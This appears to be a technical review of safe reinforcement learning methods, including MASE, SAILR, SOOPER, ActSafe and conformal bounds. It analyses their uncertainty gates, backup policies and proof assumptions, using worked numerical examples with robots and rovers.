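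The proof also has a gap in environments with randomness, because it is based on the total reward of one episode, whereas the learner maximises the average over episodes. Suppose route A earns 50 but, once in 1,000 episodes, leads to a dead end where every action breaks the limit. Route B earns 10 and never leads to a dead end. The original problem rules out route A, since the limit must hold with probability one. In the surrogate problem, a penalty of 174 lowers the average return of route A only to about 49.8, so the learner prefers it. The penalty would have to exceed about 40,000 for the learner to prefer route B. The agent remains safe, since it stops at the dead end, but it has not learned the best policy for the original problem. Sun and colleagues avoided this gap by restricting their similar theorem to deterministic environments.

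The best policy in the theorem never triggers an emergency stop, but emergency stops ended 24 of the last 100 episodes in PointGoal1 and 46 in CarGoal1. So by the end of training the learner had not found such a policy, or at least not one that the gate would let through.

### Learning about actions that the gate forbids

The requirement that $\Gamma\le\zeta/2$ everywhere includes actions that the gate blocks, whose costs the agent can't measure. The proof only needs small bounds along the best policy's route and for at least one action in every dead-end state. But the gate may at first block parts of that route too, so the agent still needs information from another source.

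In the theoretical version of MASE, it comes from shared features. A generalised linear model describes each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi$, and assumes that the cost is $f(\phi^\top\theta)$. The designer knows the features and the link function $f$, and the agent learns the weights $\theta$. The uncertainty bound is

$$\Gamma=C_g\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

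where the sum runs over past measurements, $I$ is the identity matrix and $C_g$ is a constant.

Suppose the rover's two features are the slope and the softness of the ground. It drives 1,000 times over gentle slopes of hard ground, with features $(0.3,0)$, and 1,000 times over flat, soft ground, with features $(0,0.3)$. For a steep, soft slope with features $(0.7,0.7)$, the square root then falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The rover has never driven on such a slope, but it can estimate both weights from the two sets of safe measurements.

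This works only if the effects of slope and softness combine as the model assumes. If soft ground gives way above a certain slope, no choice of weights describes the cost, and the model's predictions will be wrong even where its uncertainty is low. The designer also has to choose $C_g$, because the published formula contains a constant that Wachi and colleagues leave unspecified. They prove that a suitable value exists but don't give one.

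A Gaussian process can spread information much less widely. With the common radial basis function kernel, which Wachi and colleagues used in Safety Gym, the correlation between two inputs a distance $r$ apart is $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly correlation falls with distance. At a distance of $\ell$ the correlation is 0.61, and unlimited data at one input would shrink the bound at the other by about 20%. At $2\ell$ the correlation is 0.14 and the bound shrinks by 1%. Measurements at many inputs can shrink the bound further, but the benefit still fades with distance. If a wide strip of forbidden ground separates the rover from a good route, the bounds on the far side may never become small.

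### The length of the burn-in period

For the linear version, Wachi and colleagues also bound the regret, but only from some episode $n^*$ onwards. With high probability,

$$\sum_{n=n^*}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big)\le\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{d^3(N-n^*)}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Four times as many episodes at most double the total loss, so the average loss per episode at least halves. Before $n^*$, the agent is safe, but the theorem puts no limit on how much reward it gives up.

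The burn-in period lasts until all bounds along the agent's path are at most $\zeta/2$. Its length depends on the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $\Lambda$, which measures how well the data cover the least explored combination of features. According to the published lemma, $\lambda\ge 2C_g/\zeta$ is enough. The proof contains an error, however. For features of length at most 1,

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}},$$

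whereas the proof uses $1/\lambda$, which is smaller. The correct condition is

$$\lambda\ge\left(\frac{2C_g}{\zeta}\right)^2.$$

With $C_g=30$ and $\zeta=0.2$, this raises the required $\lambda$ from 300 to 90,000. At $\lambda=300$ the bound could still be as wide as 1.7, which is useless for costs between 0 and 1.

Each measurement adds at most 1 to the sum of the $d$ eigenvalues. With ten features, even perfectly balanced data therefore needs about 900,000 measurements for each eigenvalue to reach 90,000, while the uncorrected condition needs 3,000 measurements. With 100 steps per episode, that is 9,000 episodes instead of 30. The published definition of $\Lambda$ uses only one measurement per episode, while the lemma counts all $H$. Unless the model pools the measurements from all steps, the burn-in takes another 100 times as long.

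The lemma also relies on a result for independent samples from a fixed distribution, which an agent in training does not produce. Its policy changes, and as it improves it tends to repeat the same route, leaving some combinations of features unexplored. This does not affect the safety theorem or the growth rate of the regret after burn-in, but burn-in may last much longer than the lemma implies and may never end.

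### What a Gaussian process needs to know

For a Gaussian process, the uncertainty bound is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the model's own estimate of its typical error after $n$ measurements. Up to constants, the standard result is

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\Big(B+4\omega\sqrt{\nu_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\,\sigma_n(s,a).$$

Here $\omega$ is a limit on the measurement noise, $\nu_n$ measures how much $n$ measurements can reveal about the function, and $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of the cost function. The norm is larger for functions that vary more, or more sharply, than expected under the kernel. The formula printed by Wachi and colleagues squares the factor in brackets and uses the variance instead of the standard deviation. This is presumably a notation error, but code that follows the printed formula will compute the square of the correct width, such as 0.09 instead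 of 0.3.

With the correct formula, the guarantee holds for all inputs and all $n$ at once, so it covers the whole of training. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that it holds even if an adversary chooses the function, provided that the function's norm stays below $B$. But the designer must know the kernel, the noise limit and $B$ before the agent takes its first step.

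Safety Gym does not meet these conditions. Its cost jumps at the edge of a hazard, and a function with a jump has no finite norm under a radial basis function kernel, because that kernel's space contains only smooth functions. So the Gaussian process theorem does not apply to the main experiments on MASE. The zero violations in those experiments are also weak evidence for the bound, since the gate rarely depends on it under an episode budget.

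A smaller experiment by Wachi and colleagues is a better test because its limit applies to every step. MASE never broke a limit in 100 random 20-by-20 grid worlds. SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm designed for fixed limits, also never broke a fixed limit, but when the limit changed over time, it violated it in 87 episodes. These worlds are far simpler than a robot's surroundings.

### What happens when the width is a guess

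The most detailed test of Gaussian process bounds comes from Bayesian optimisation, which tunes settings by trial and error in few attempts. SafeOpt is a version that uses the same kind of bound as MASE and tries only settings it classifies as safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that all known implementations replaced the theoretical multiple of $\sigma_n$ with a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

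They tested the constant 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set. On average, the function left the bound at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between functions. They took the measurements from an interval a quarter as wide as the one on which they checked the bound. Many failures may therefore have been in places without data, which is also where a gate has to evaluate blocked actions.

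Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function to see whether bad bounds lead to unsafe trials.

| How SafeOpt set the width | Runs with a violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Theoretical formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Theoretical formula with the norm set too low, at 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula used $\delta=0.01$, so at most about 100 runs should have failed. Fewer failed with the right norm, but more than 13 times that limit failed when the norm was wrong. These were easy conditions, with a single input, a known kernel and well-behaved noise.

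Nobody knows how to obtain the norm in practice. Engineers can often say how fast a temperature or a tilt may change, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn this into a norm for any realistic case. Choosing a huge value to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because it is unclear how large the value must be, and the bounds become so wide that exploration stops.

One response is to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this separately for different regions so that the algorithm can be less cautious where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. But the data must come from trials that are already safe. Fiedler and colleagues raise this objection against estimating a function's maximum slope, and it applies equally to the norm.

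Their own proposal uses a slope limit $L$ and a noise limit $E$ that the engineer supplies. Translated to costs, an untried action at distance $r$ from a measured one costs at most

$$\text{measured cost}+E+Lr.$$

If the rover measured a tilt of 0.30, with $E=0.02$ and $L=0.5$, a move at distance 0.3 has a worst-case tilt of $0.30+0.02+0.5\times0.3=0.47$, which is safe under a limit of 0.5. The guarantee holds with certainty if $E$ and $L$ are right, and an engineer can at least argue about whether they are. It still doesn't cover Safety Gym's cost, which has no maximum slope, but a designer could limit a continuous quantity instead, such as the distance to the nearest hazard.

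### Deep models and ensembles

An ordinary Gaussian process is slow on large datasets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For Safety Gym, Wachi and colleagues used a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next and summarises the data with 128 representative points. This can handle many sensor readings, but the calculation is approximate and the formula for $\Gamma$ no longer applies, so the resulting gate is a heuristic that follows the pattern of the theorem.

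Neural ensembles are another common choice. The designer trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, but they can agree on a wrong answer. No theorem relates the size of the disagreement to the size of the error, so the designer has to choose the multiplier between them by experiment.

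*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) presents a Gaussian process algorithm with proofs and an ensemble version for harder tasks. Unlike MASE, ActSafe takes the cost function as known and learns the dynamics, which describe how the next state depends on the current state and action. It also limits the expected cost of an episode rather than the cost of each step.

The version of ActSafe with proofs keeps every dynamics model that is consistent with the uncertainty bounds. It calculates a policy's highest expected cost under any of these models, and runs the policy only if that cost, or the cost of a very similar policy plus a correction, is within the budget. It starts with policies already known to be safe, then runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, so that the bounds shrink and more policies qualify.

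With probability at least $1-\delta$, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode, and after enough episodes its policy is nearly as good as the best one it could reach without crossing unsafe policies. The guarantee doesn't cover better policies that lie beyond such a gap. It is weaker than the optimality theorem for MASE, but it doesn't require the uncertainty bound to be small in places the agent can't visit. The number of episodes required grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. The guarantee holds only if the designer knows the kernel and the norm bound, and the dynamics and the cost have limited slopes.

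The ensemble version adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted cost. As and colleagues treat this multiple as a setting to tune, and they don't count safety during 200,000 of the 5 million steps, which they use to collect data. They argue that a neural network with random initial weights can't keep an agent safe without prior knowledge. In a real application, the data-collection steps would need a simulator, existing data or close supervision.

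Their experiments support taking uncertainty into account. On two simple control tasks with Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no costs in ten episodes of exploration, whereas a version that relied on the average prediction did. On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, the ensemble version broke the constraint much less than three other methods. In another experiment, As and colleagues trained an agent for 300,000 steps in one simulation, then changed the motor's strength and the floor's friction. Without the allowance for uncertainty and a cautious optimiser, the agent did not always stay safe after the change. The experiments measured costs, not how often the truth lay within the ensemble's range, so they don't support any particular probability for that range.

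### Checking a policy against sampled models

ActSafe's search for the worst dynamics model usually cannot be done exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a finite set of $M$ models, drawn at random from a Gaussian process before training. Every policy must stay within a slightly reduced budget under all $M$ models. As data arrive, the algorithm clips each model to the uncertainty bounds.

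The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the truth. To have one within $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\varphi(\eta))}\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\varphi(\eta)$ grows as the required closeness $\eta$ gets smaller. Even if $\varphi$ were zero, two state variables, $B=3$ and $\delta=0.05$ would require about 24,000 models. With $B=5$ the number exceeds 200 billion.

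Nor can $\eta$ be large, because the reduction in the budget is

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{H^2 c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random disturbances. For 100 steps, two state variables, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, reducing the budget by no more than 1 requires a model within seven millionths of the truth. That in turn makes $\varphi$, and with it $M$, much larger.

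The experiments used 30 models. With $\delta=0.05$ and two state variables, 30 would be enough under the formula only if $B$ were below about 1.5, even with $\varphi$ at zero. The main experiments also drew a fresh random prediction at every step, which the proof does not cover. In a comparison with five training runs per task, neither this method nor the one in the proof had any violations. A third method, which draws new models after each episode, had small violations on one of the two tasks.

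A version with neural ensembles drove a remote-controlled racing car that had to get round a barrier of tyres. It started from recorded driving data and stayed within its safety budget throughout three training runs, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher safety costs. In this experiment, checking several models was safer than relying on their average, but the paper describes the ensemble version as a heuristic that its theorems do not cover.

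### Measuring the error instead of assuming it

Conformal prediction measures how far the model's predictions miss the true values on held-out data, and uses a high quantile of these errors as the uncertainty bound. With 99 held-out errors and a target of 90%, the bound is the 90th smallest error. The method needs no kernel or norm and works with any model, including a neural network.

The bound covers a new case with probability at least 90% if the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This probability is an average over possible held-out sets. The true coverage varies from set to set, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives its distribution. With 99 held-out errors, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3 percentage points.

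The safety theorem for MASE needs a stronger bound, one that is correct for all actions at once. Conformal prediction gives a bound that is correct for most cases like those in the held-out data, but the gate then selects the actions that look safest. The bound can be wrong for these far more often than its average error rate suggests, as with the 29 permitted actions earlier.

Training also breaks exchangeability. When the policy changes, the agent visits different states, so errors measured under an earlier policy may not predict errors under the current one. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes this problem for controllers that change their own safety margins, and corrects for the change in the errors. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a conformal bound much as a gate would, triggering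 a safety override if the worst predicted outcome breaks a rule. It widens the bound to allow for a change in the data, but the designer must know how large that change can be.

If no event's probability differs by more than $v$ between the held-out data and the new data, coverage can fall by at most $v$. With a target of 99% and $v=0.2$, the guaranteed coverage is 79%, and a gate that may be wrong in about a fifth of cases is of little use. Actual coverage can be higher. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics with a target of 88%, then tested it on increasingly different questions, and coverage always stayed above the theoretical minimum. This is a weak test, because the minimum drops as the questions become less similar.

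Updating the bound during training helps, but it changes the guarantee. *UNIQ* (2026) recalibrates an ensemble periodically and describes an alternative that widens the bound after each miss and narrows it otherwise. This alternative achieves the target coverage on average over time, however the data change. But 90% coverage over 1,000 steps allows 100 misses in a row, which could all occur when the rover first reaches a cliff.

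Another approach gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble what the new policy will encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the right weights depend on how much more likely each case is under the new policy than under the old one, and that this ratio is hard to calculate when there are many sensor readings. The paper also assumes that the agent starts with one safe policy.

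## What should take over when the learner may not act?

MASE relies on an emergency stop that works in every state, incurs no cost and puts the agent back at the start. Wendl and colleagues object that such a stop amounts to stopping time, and that few machines have one. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the gate has no permitted actions left when this car is 10 metres from a wall, the car will hit it even if it brakes at once.

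Wachi and colleagues themselves call the emergency stop a major limitation. They argue that calling in a person is usually better than risking a violation, but concede that this is expensive if the agent is somewhere remote or hazardous. Their planetary rover is an extreme case, since nobody can carry it back to its starting point. Even in a laboratory, the 154 stops in the PointGoal1 experiment would have taken a technician almost 26 hours if each took ten minutes.

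An emergency stop prevents harm and resets the agent. Most alternatives prevent harm with a backup policy and reset the agent only at the normal end of an episode.

### Comparing the learner with its backup

For a wheeled robot, the backup policy might simply be to brake. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, built a gate around such a policy and named it SAILR. Besides the backup policy $\pi_b$, it needs an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the risk that the agent reaches an unsafe state if it takes action $a$ now and follows the backup afterwards. The backup takes over if

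$$q(s,a)-q(s,\pi_b)>\tau,$$

where $q(s,\pi_b)$ is the risk of following the backup straight away and $\tau$ is a threshold. The gate therefore looks at how much risk the learner's action would add.

The table applies this rule to a rover with $\tau=0.05$ and compares it with a gate that blocks any action with a risk above 0.10.

| Proposed action | Its risk | Backup's risk | Added risk | Who acts under SAILR | Who acts under a fixed limit of 0.10 |
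|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope, firm ground | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | learner | learner |
| Steep slope, firm ground | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | backup | learner |
| Staying on a crumbling ledge | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | backup | backup |
| Driving off the ledge | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | learner | backup |

On the ledge, braking is a poor backup because the ground is giving way. The fixed limit gives the backup control even though the learner has proposed a safer action. Wagener and colleagues expect such states to exist because they assume only that the backup is safe from the starting state. Where the backup can't help, their rule lets the learner look for a better action.

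The gated agent's failure probability equals the backup's failure probability from the starting state plus the expected sum of the risk its actions add. If no action added risk, the agent would be at least as safe as the backup alone.

### An interruption as the end of the episode

When the backup takes over, the robot keeps moving, but the learner's episode ends. In the surrogate problem, the blocked action receives a reward of $-k$ and leads to a final state with no further reward. Wagener and colleagues set $k=1$ in their main theorem. The learner's data end with the action it proposed, since that action ended the episode. Recording the backup's action instead would assign the penalty to the wrong action.

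In this set-up, the learner earns zero reward after an accident, so it loses more by being interrupted than by crashing. This is deliberate, because the learner should end up with a policy that never needs interrupting and can run without the gate after training.

A penalty of 1 is enough for SAILR because every state has at least one permitted action, since the least risky action is never riskier than the backup. Rewards are never negative, so a policy that takes a blocked action can always improve its return by taking a permitted one instead. The optimality theorem for MASE requires huge penalties. Under MASE, the agent can reach a dead end where the gate permits no action, and the reward it collected on the way there may outweigh a small penalty.

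SAILR loses this advantage if its backup is an external kill switch, because the learner can't choose to do what the kill switch does. Wagener and colleagues then need the extra assumption that wherever the gate might interrupt the learner, the learner also has an action the gate would permit. One of their experiments used a reset as the backup and estimated risk with a rule of thumb, which probably broke this assumption. The learner was safe during training but consistently unsafe once it ran without the gate.

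### How safe SAILR is, and what it costs

Let $F$ be the probability of failure, with an accident $h$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^h$. Whatever the learner proposes, the gated agent satisfies

$$F\le q(s_1,\pi_b)+\frac{\tau+e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $e$ measures how overoptimistic the risk estimates can be from one step to the next. If an action has an estimated risk of 0.02 but leads to states where the backup's discounted risk averages 0.03, then $e$ is at least 0.01.

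The bound divides $\tau+e$ by $1-\gamma$, so even small values can add a lot to it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold of 0.05 in the rover example adds 5, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A tighter bound from the middle of the proof still allows a failure probability of 0.84 if the backup's own risk is 0.01. To add no more than 0.01 to the backup's risk, $\tau+e$ has to be at most 0.0001.

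Risk estimates would therefore have to be extremely accurate. If each estimate can be wrong by up to $u$, then $e$ can grow by $(1+\gamma)u$. Even with a threshold of zero, $u$ must be about 0.00005 or less to add no more than 0.01 to the failure probability, and nobody can guarantee that accuracy for a neural network. Planning with a correct model of the environment reduces $e$, but slowly. At $\gamma=0.99$, planning 100 steps ahead still leaves 37% of it.

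A pessimistic estimate avoids the problem, because $e$ is zero if the estimated risk of every action is at least as high as the average risk in the states it leads to. SAILR has no separate uncertainty bound, so uncertainty can affect the gate only through such an estimate. Otherwise, the gate allows an action with a low estimated risk even if there is hardly any data about it.

The estimates must also be more pessimistic for unfamiliar actions than for the backup. Adding 0.1 to every estimate would leave the differences between them unchanged, so the gate would interrupt no more often than before.

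Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With $\gamma=0.99$, an accident certain to happen 460 steps from now counts as a risk of less than 1%. The bound therefore barely limits the risk of an accident in the second half of a 1,000-step episode.

The gate costs reward if it would interrupt the best policy. Let $P$ be the discounted probability that it does so, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best return in the surrogate problem. Then

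$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\Big(k+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P+\varepsilon.$$

If rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. With $P=0.02$ and $k=1$, the gate lowers the return by at most about 2. When $P$ is close to 1, the gate nearly always interrupts the best policy early on, and the bound allows the whole return to be lost.

This comparison applies to the learner's policy running without the gate, which has a failure probability at most $\varepsilon/k$ higher than the gated agent's. If returns can reach 100 and the penalty $k$ is 1, keeping this difference below 0.01 requires a return within 0.01 of the best. Raising $k$ to 100 allows a shortfall of 1, but increases the factor in front of $P$ from 101 to 200. A larger penalty therefore makes the final policy safer but weakens the guarantee on reward.

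Wendl and colleagues criticise SAILR because its guarantee on the final policy is useful only if interruptions become rare, and Wagener and colleagues give no conditions under which this happens. SAILR can optionally refine its risk estimates with new data. Choosing a better backup also helps. Wagener and colleagues prove that, among the rules that offer the best possible safety, the one with the safest possible backup leaves the learner the most freedom. A designer with several backups, such as braking and turning away, can combine them by using whichever has the lowest estimated risk in each state.

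### Keeping enough budget for the backup

SAILR limits the risk of an accident. SOOPER, the algorithm behind Wendl and colleagues' forward-looking gate, limits the expected cost of an episode. Let $C_h$ be the discounted cost before step $h$. The learner may act if

$$C_h+\gamma^{h-1}Q_n(s_h,a_h)<d,$$

where $Q_n$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the learner's action now and following the backup from then on. If the sum reaches the budget $d$, the backup takes over until the end of the episode.

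As with ActSafe, searching for the worst plausible model is intractable. SOOPER uses the average prediction of its model instead and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i\big(c(s_i,a_i)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_i,a_i)\|\big)\Big].$$

The sum starts from the proposed state and action, and $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty is at least as large as the most that model errors could add to the backup's cost.

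The following trace leaves out discounting. A robot with a budget of 20 is on a dangerous patch of floor, where each step costs 1. The forecast includes the cost of the current step.

| Step | Cost so far | Forecast cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | learner |
| 51 | 13 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 19.5 | learner |
| 52 | 14 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 21.5 | backup |

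At step 52 the learner proposes going further into the patch, and the total exceeds the budget. The backup can still get out within budget because the check at step 51 allowed for a handover at step 52. In a later episode, better data might reduce the charge at step 52 to 1.0. The total would then be 19.5, and the learner could continue.

The backup keeps the agent moving after a handover, so the model continues to receive data until the episode ends. An emergency stop would have ended the episode early.

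The theoretical value of $\lambda$ is very large. For costs of at most 1 and a kernel with values of at most 1, it is

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\omega},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ the multiple of $\sigma_n$ in the model's uncertainty bound, and $\omega$ the size of the random disturbances. With $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta=2$ and $\omega=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. To keep the total charge below 1, the model's uncertainty would have to average less than two millionths per step. Smaller disturbances make $\lambda$ even larger, because random motion blurs the difference between a correct prediction and a slightly wrong one. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues use a neural ensemble and try several values of $\lambda$.

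### A gap in the safety theorem

SOOPER's guarantee covers every training episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes Gaussian disturbances, a known kernel and norm bound for the dynamics, and known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change. The backup also has to meet the budget from the start under every model that is plausible before training.

However, the proof is missing a case in which the agent can exceed its budget. Suppose the budget is 20 and the robot is about to step onto a slippery slope. Half the time it keeps its footing, and the backup could then finish the episode at no cost. Otherwise it slides into a pit, and even the backup incurs a cost of 36 climbing out. The expected cost is 18, which is within the budget, so the gate permits the step even if the model is perfect.

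If the robot keeps its footing, it has incurred no cost so far, and the gate will let the learner take an action with a cost of 19. If it slides, the backup takes over and the episode's total cost is 36. The average is 27.5, well over the budget. The proof fails because it averages over all outcomes of the previous action, whereas the backup takes over only after the bad ones. Low costs in the episodes without a slide were supposed to offset the high costs in the others, but the gate lets the learner add cost in those episodes too.

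The gap disappears if the environment has no randomness, and it matters less if chance has little effect on the backup's future cost. Although the proof does not establish the theorem as stated, Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER met its constraint throughout their experiments.

Counting losses differently would fix this. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider medical treatment, where each episode is a patient and exploring means trying a treatment that may be worse than the best known one. They add up the reward each action is expected to lose compared with a baseline policy, and never subtract anything for good luck or for doing better later. Once the total exceeds half the patient's exploration budget, the baseline takes over. The other half covers the last exploratory action, which they assume can't lose more than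 that.

The same method works for cost. The gate would charge 18 for stepping onto the slope, which is the expected cost the step adds if the backup could otherwise have avoided all cost. A robot that keeps its footing would then have only 2 left, so the gate would block the action that costs 19, and the expected cost would stay at 18. These charges are the cost version of the added risk in SAILR. SAILR limits the charge for each step, so its bound grows with the length of the episode, but limiting the total charge avoids this growth.

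### What the learner gains or loses by a handover

A fixed penalty for interruptions can make the learner too cautious. Suppose a careful route earns a reward of 40, while another earns 30 before the backup takes over and earns a further 20. The second route is better if the backup will always be available. But with SAILR's penalty of −1, the learner's return for that route is 29, because the backup's 20 isn't counted, so the learner chooses the careful route.

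SOOPER also ends the learner's episode at a handover, but the final reward is a pessimistic forecast of what the backup will earn from there. The learner's return for the second route is therefore up to 50. Nobody has to tune a penalty, and the learner avoids a handover only if it can do better by itself. But the learned policy may still depend on the backup, and SOOPER's guarantees apply to the policy and backup together. SAILR loses some reward but produces a policy that can run alone.

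The learner in SOOPER trains on episodes simulated with the learned model, where unsafe behaviour harms nobody. It earns a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect the data that would let the gate permit more of its actions. The practical form of MASE has no such incentive.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret from the first episode onwards:

$$R(N)\le O\big(\nu^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big),$$

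where $\nu$ measures how much the data from $N$ episodes can reveal about the dynamics. This is a stronger kind of result than the one for MASE, which puts no limit on the loss during the burn-in period. The average loss per episode shrinks if $\nu$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. The radial basis function kernel satisfies this condition in the long run. With six state and action variables, though, $\nu$ grows roughly as the seventh power of $\ln N$, so $\nu^{7/2}$ is above $10^{20}$ after 1,000 episodes. The bound is no help in predicting the loss in a training run of realistic length.

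The regret theorem also requires a stronger backup, whose expected future cost must be no higher than the best safe policy's in every state, including states that the backup would never visit by itself. Suppose the best policy crosses a narrow bridge at an expected cost of 2, but the backup learned to drive on open ground and would incur a cost of 30 from the middle of the bridge. With a budget of 20, the gate permanently keeps the learner off the bridge, however accurate the model becomes. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this and say that SOOPER then finds the best policy among those from which the backup can always take over safely.

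The backup must also vary its actions at random. The proof estimates how much the agent can learn about blocked actions from the backup's actions, so the backup must sometimes try actions similar to the blocked ones. The bound contains the factor $\exp(D^2/2s^2)$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions and $s$ is the spread of the backup's random variation. For a robot with two controls that each range from −1 to 1, $D^2$ is 8. A spread of 0.1 makes the factor larger than $10^{170}$. A spread of 1 reduces it to about 55, but the backup then moves the controls too erratically to be very cautious.

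### Exploring late in an episode

If a gate lets the learner act until a budget runs out, the learner tends to collect its exploratory data near the start of episodes. Xu and colleagues show that this can prevent the agent from ever learning the best policy. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the exploration budget is 10, and each exploratory step counts as 2 against the budget. The total passes 5 after three steps, so the baseline takes over at step 4 in every episode. If some states occur only near the end, the agent never tries anything new in them.

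Xu and colleagues spread one exploratory run over several episodes. The algorithm records the state in which the baseline took over. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. In the example, collecting 20 exploratory steps takes at least seven episodes. Xu and colleagues prove that the regret grows with the number of episodes at a similar rate to an unrestricted explorer's.

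The algorithm re-estimates the baseline from all the data after each episode, so the baseline improves and no one has to provide a good policy in advance. If the agent discovers a better treatment, later patients must receive that treatment or one only slightly worse.

The assumptions rule out the most dangerous environments. No single action may use up more than half the exploration budget, so one wrong action can't be a disaster. Every policy must also be able to get from any state to any other within half an episode on average, which is impossible if the robot can break. The limit applies to lost reward, so it protects patients only as far as the reward accounts for everything that could harm them.

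### Learning to get back

Earlier work had the agent learn its own fallback. In *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2018), the agent learns one policy for the task and another for returning to the start. Before each step, it estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards, and abandons the attempt if the estimate is too low. This was meant to reduce how often a person has to reset the robot. Wachi and colleagues name this approach as the way to remove the emergency stop from MASE, but leave it to future work.

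A learned reset policy is least reliable at the beginning, when the agent needs it most. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by having the agent learn about danger from recorded data, including examples of violations, before it starts the task. A recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk of the learner's action exceeds a fixed limit. Someone has to collect those violations in a simulator or under supervision. Wagener and colleagues criticise both methods for considering only the risk of the learner's action, without comparing it with the backup's risk, which can make the gate too strict where the backup is of no use.

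### Asking for help

A person can also decide what the agent should do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that may make irreparable mistakes but can consult a mentor. The agent tries to maximise the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Small risks add up, so a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step gives only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

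Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To do better, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, and that an action that is right in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Under these assumptions, their algorithm asks for help less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. It asks when the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. This rule works like an uncertainty gate, but uses distance from known cases instead of an uncertainty bound.

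*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes, where an action also affects later states. The agent needs no resets, even if some of its actions can't be undone. The number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of steps.

These results assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. A rover on level ground can wait for an answer, but a car approaching a bend would first have to come to a safe stop, which requires the same assumption as MASE. The mentor must also be competent, since the agent can only find out from the mentor which mistakes are fatal.

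### What each fallback needs before training

| Fallback | Needed before training | Needed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop (MASE) | enough knowledge to permit one action at the start | a stop that is safe in every state and returns the agent to the start |
| Backup policy in SAILR | a backup that is safe from the start, the set of unsafe states, and a very accurate or suitably pessimistic risk estimate | the backup |
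| Backup policy in SOOPER | a backup that meets the budget under every plausible model, and a reliable uncertainty bound for the dynamics | the backup, and a reset after each episode |
| Re-estimated baseline (Xu and colleagues) | assurance that no single action does serious harm | a way to reach every state again |
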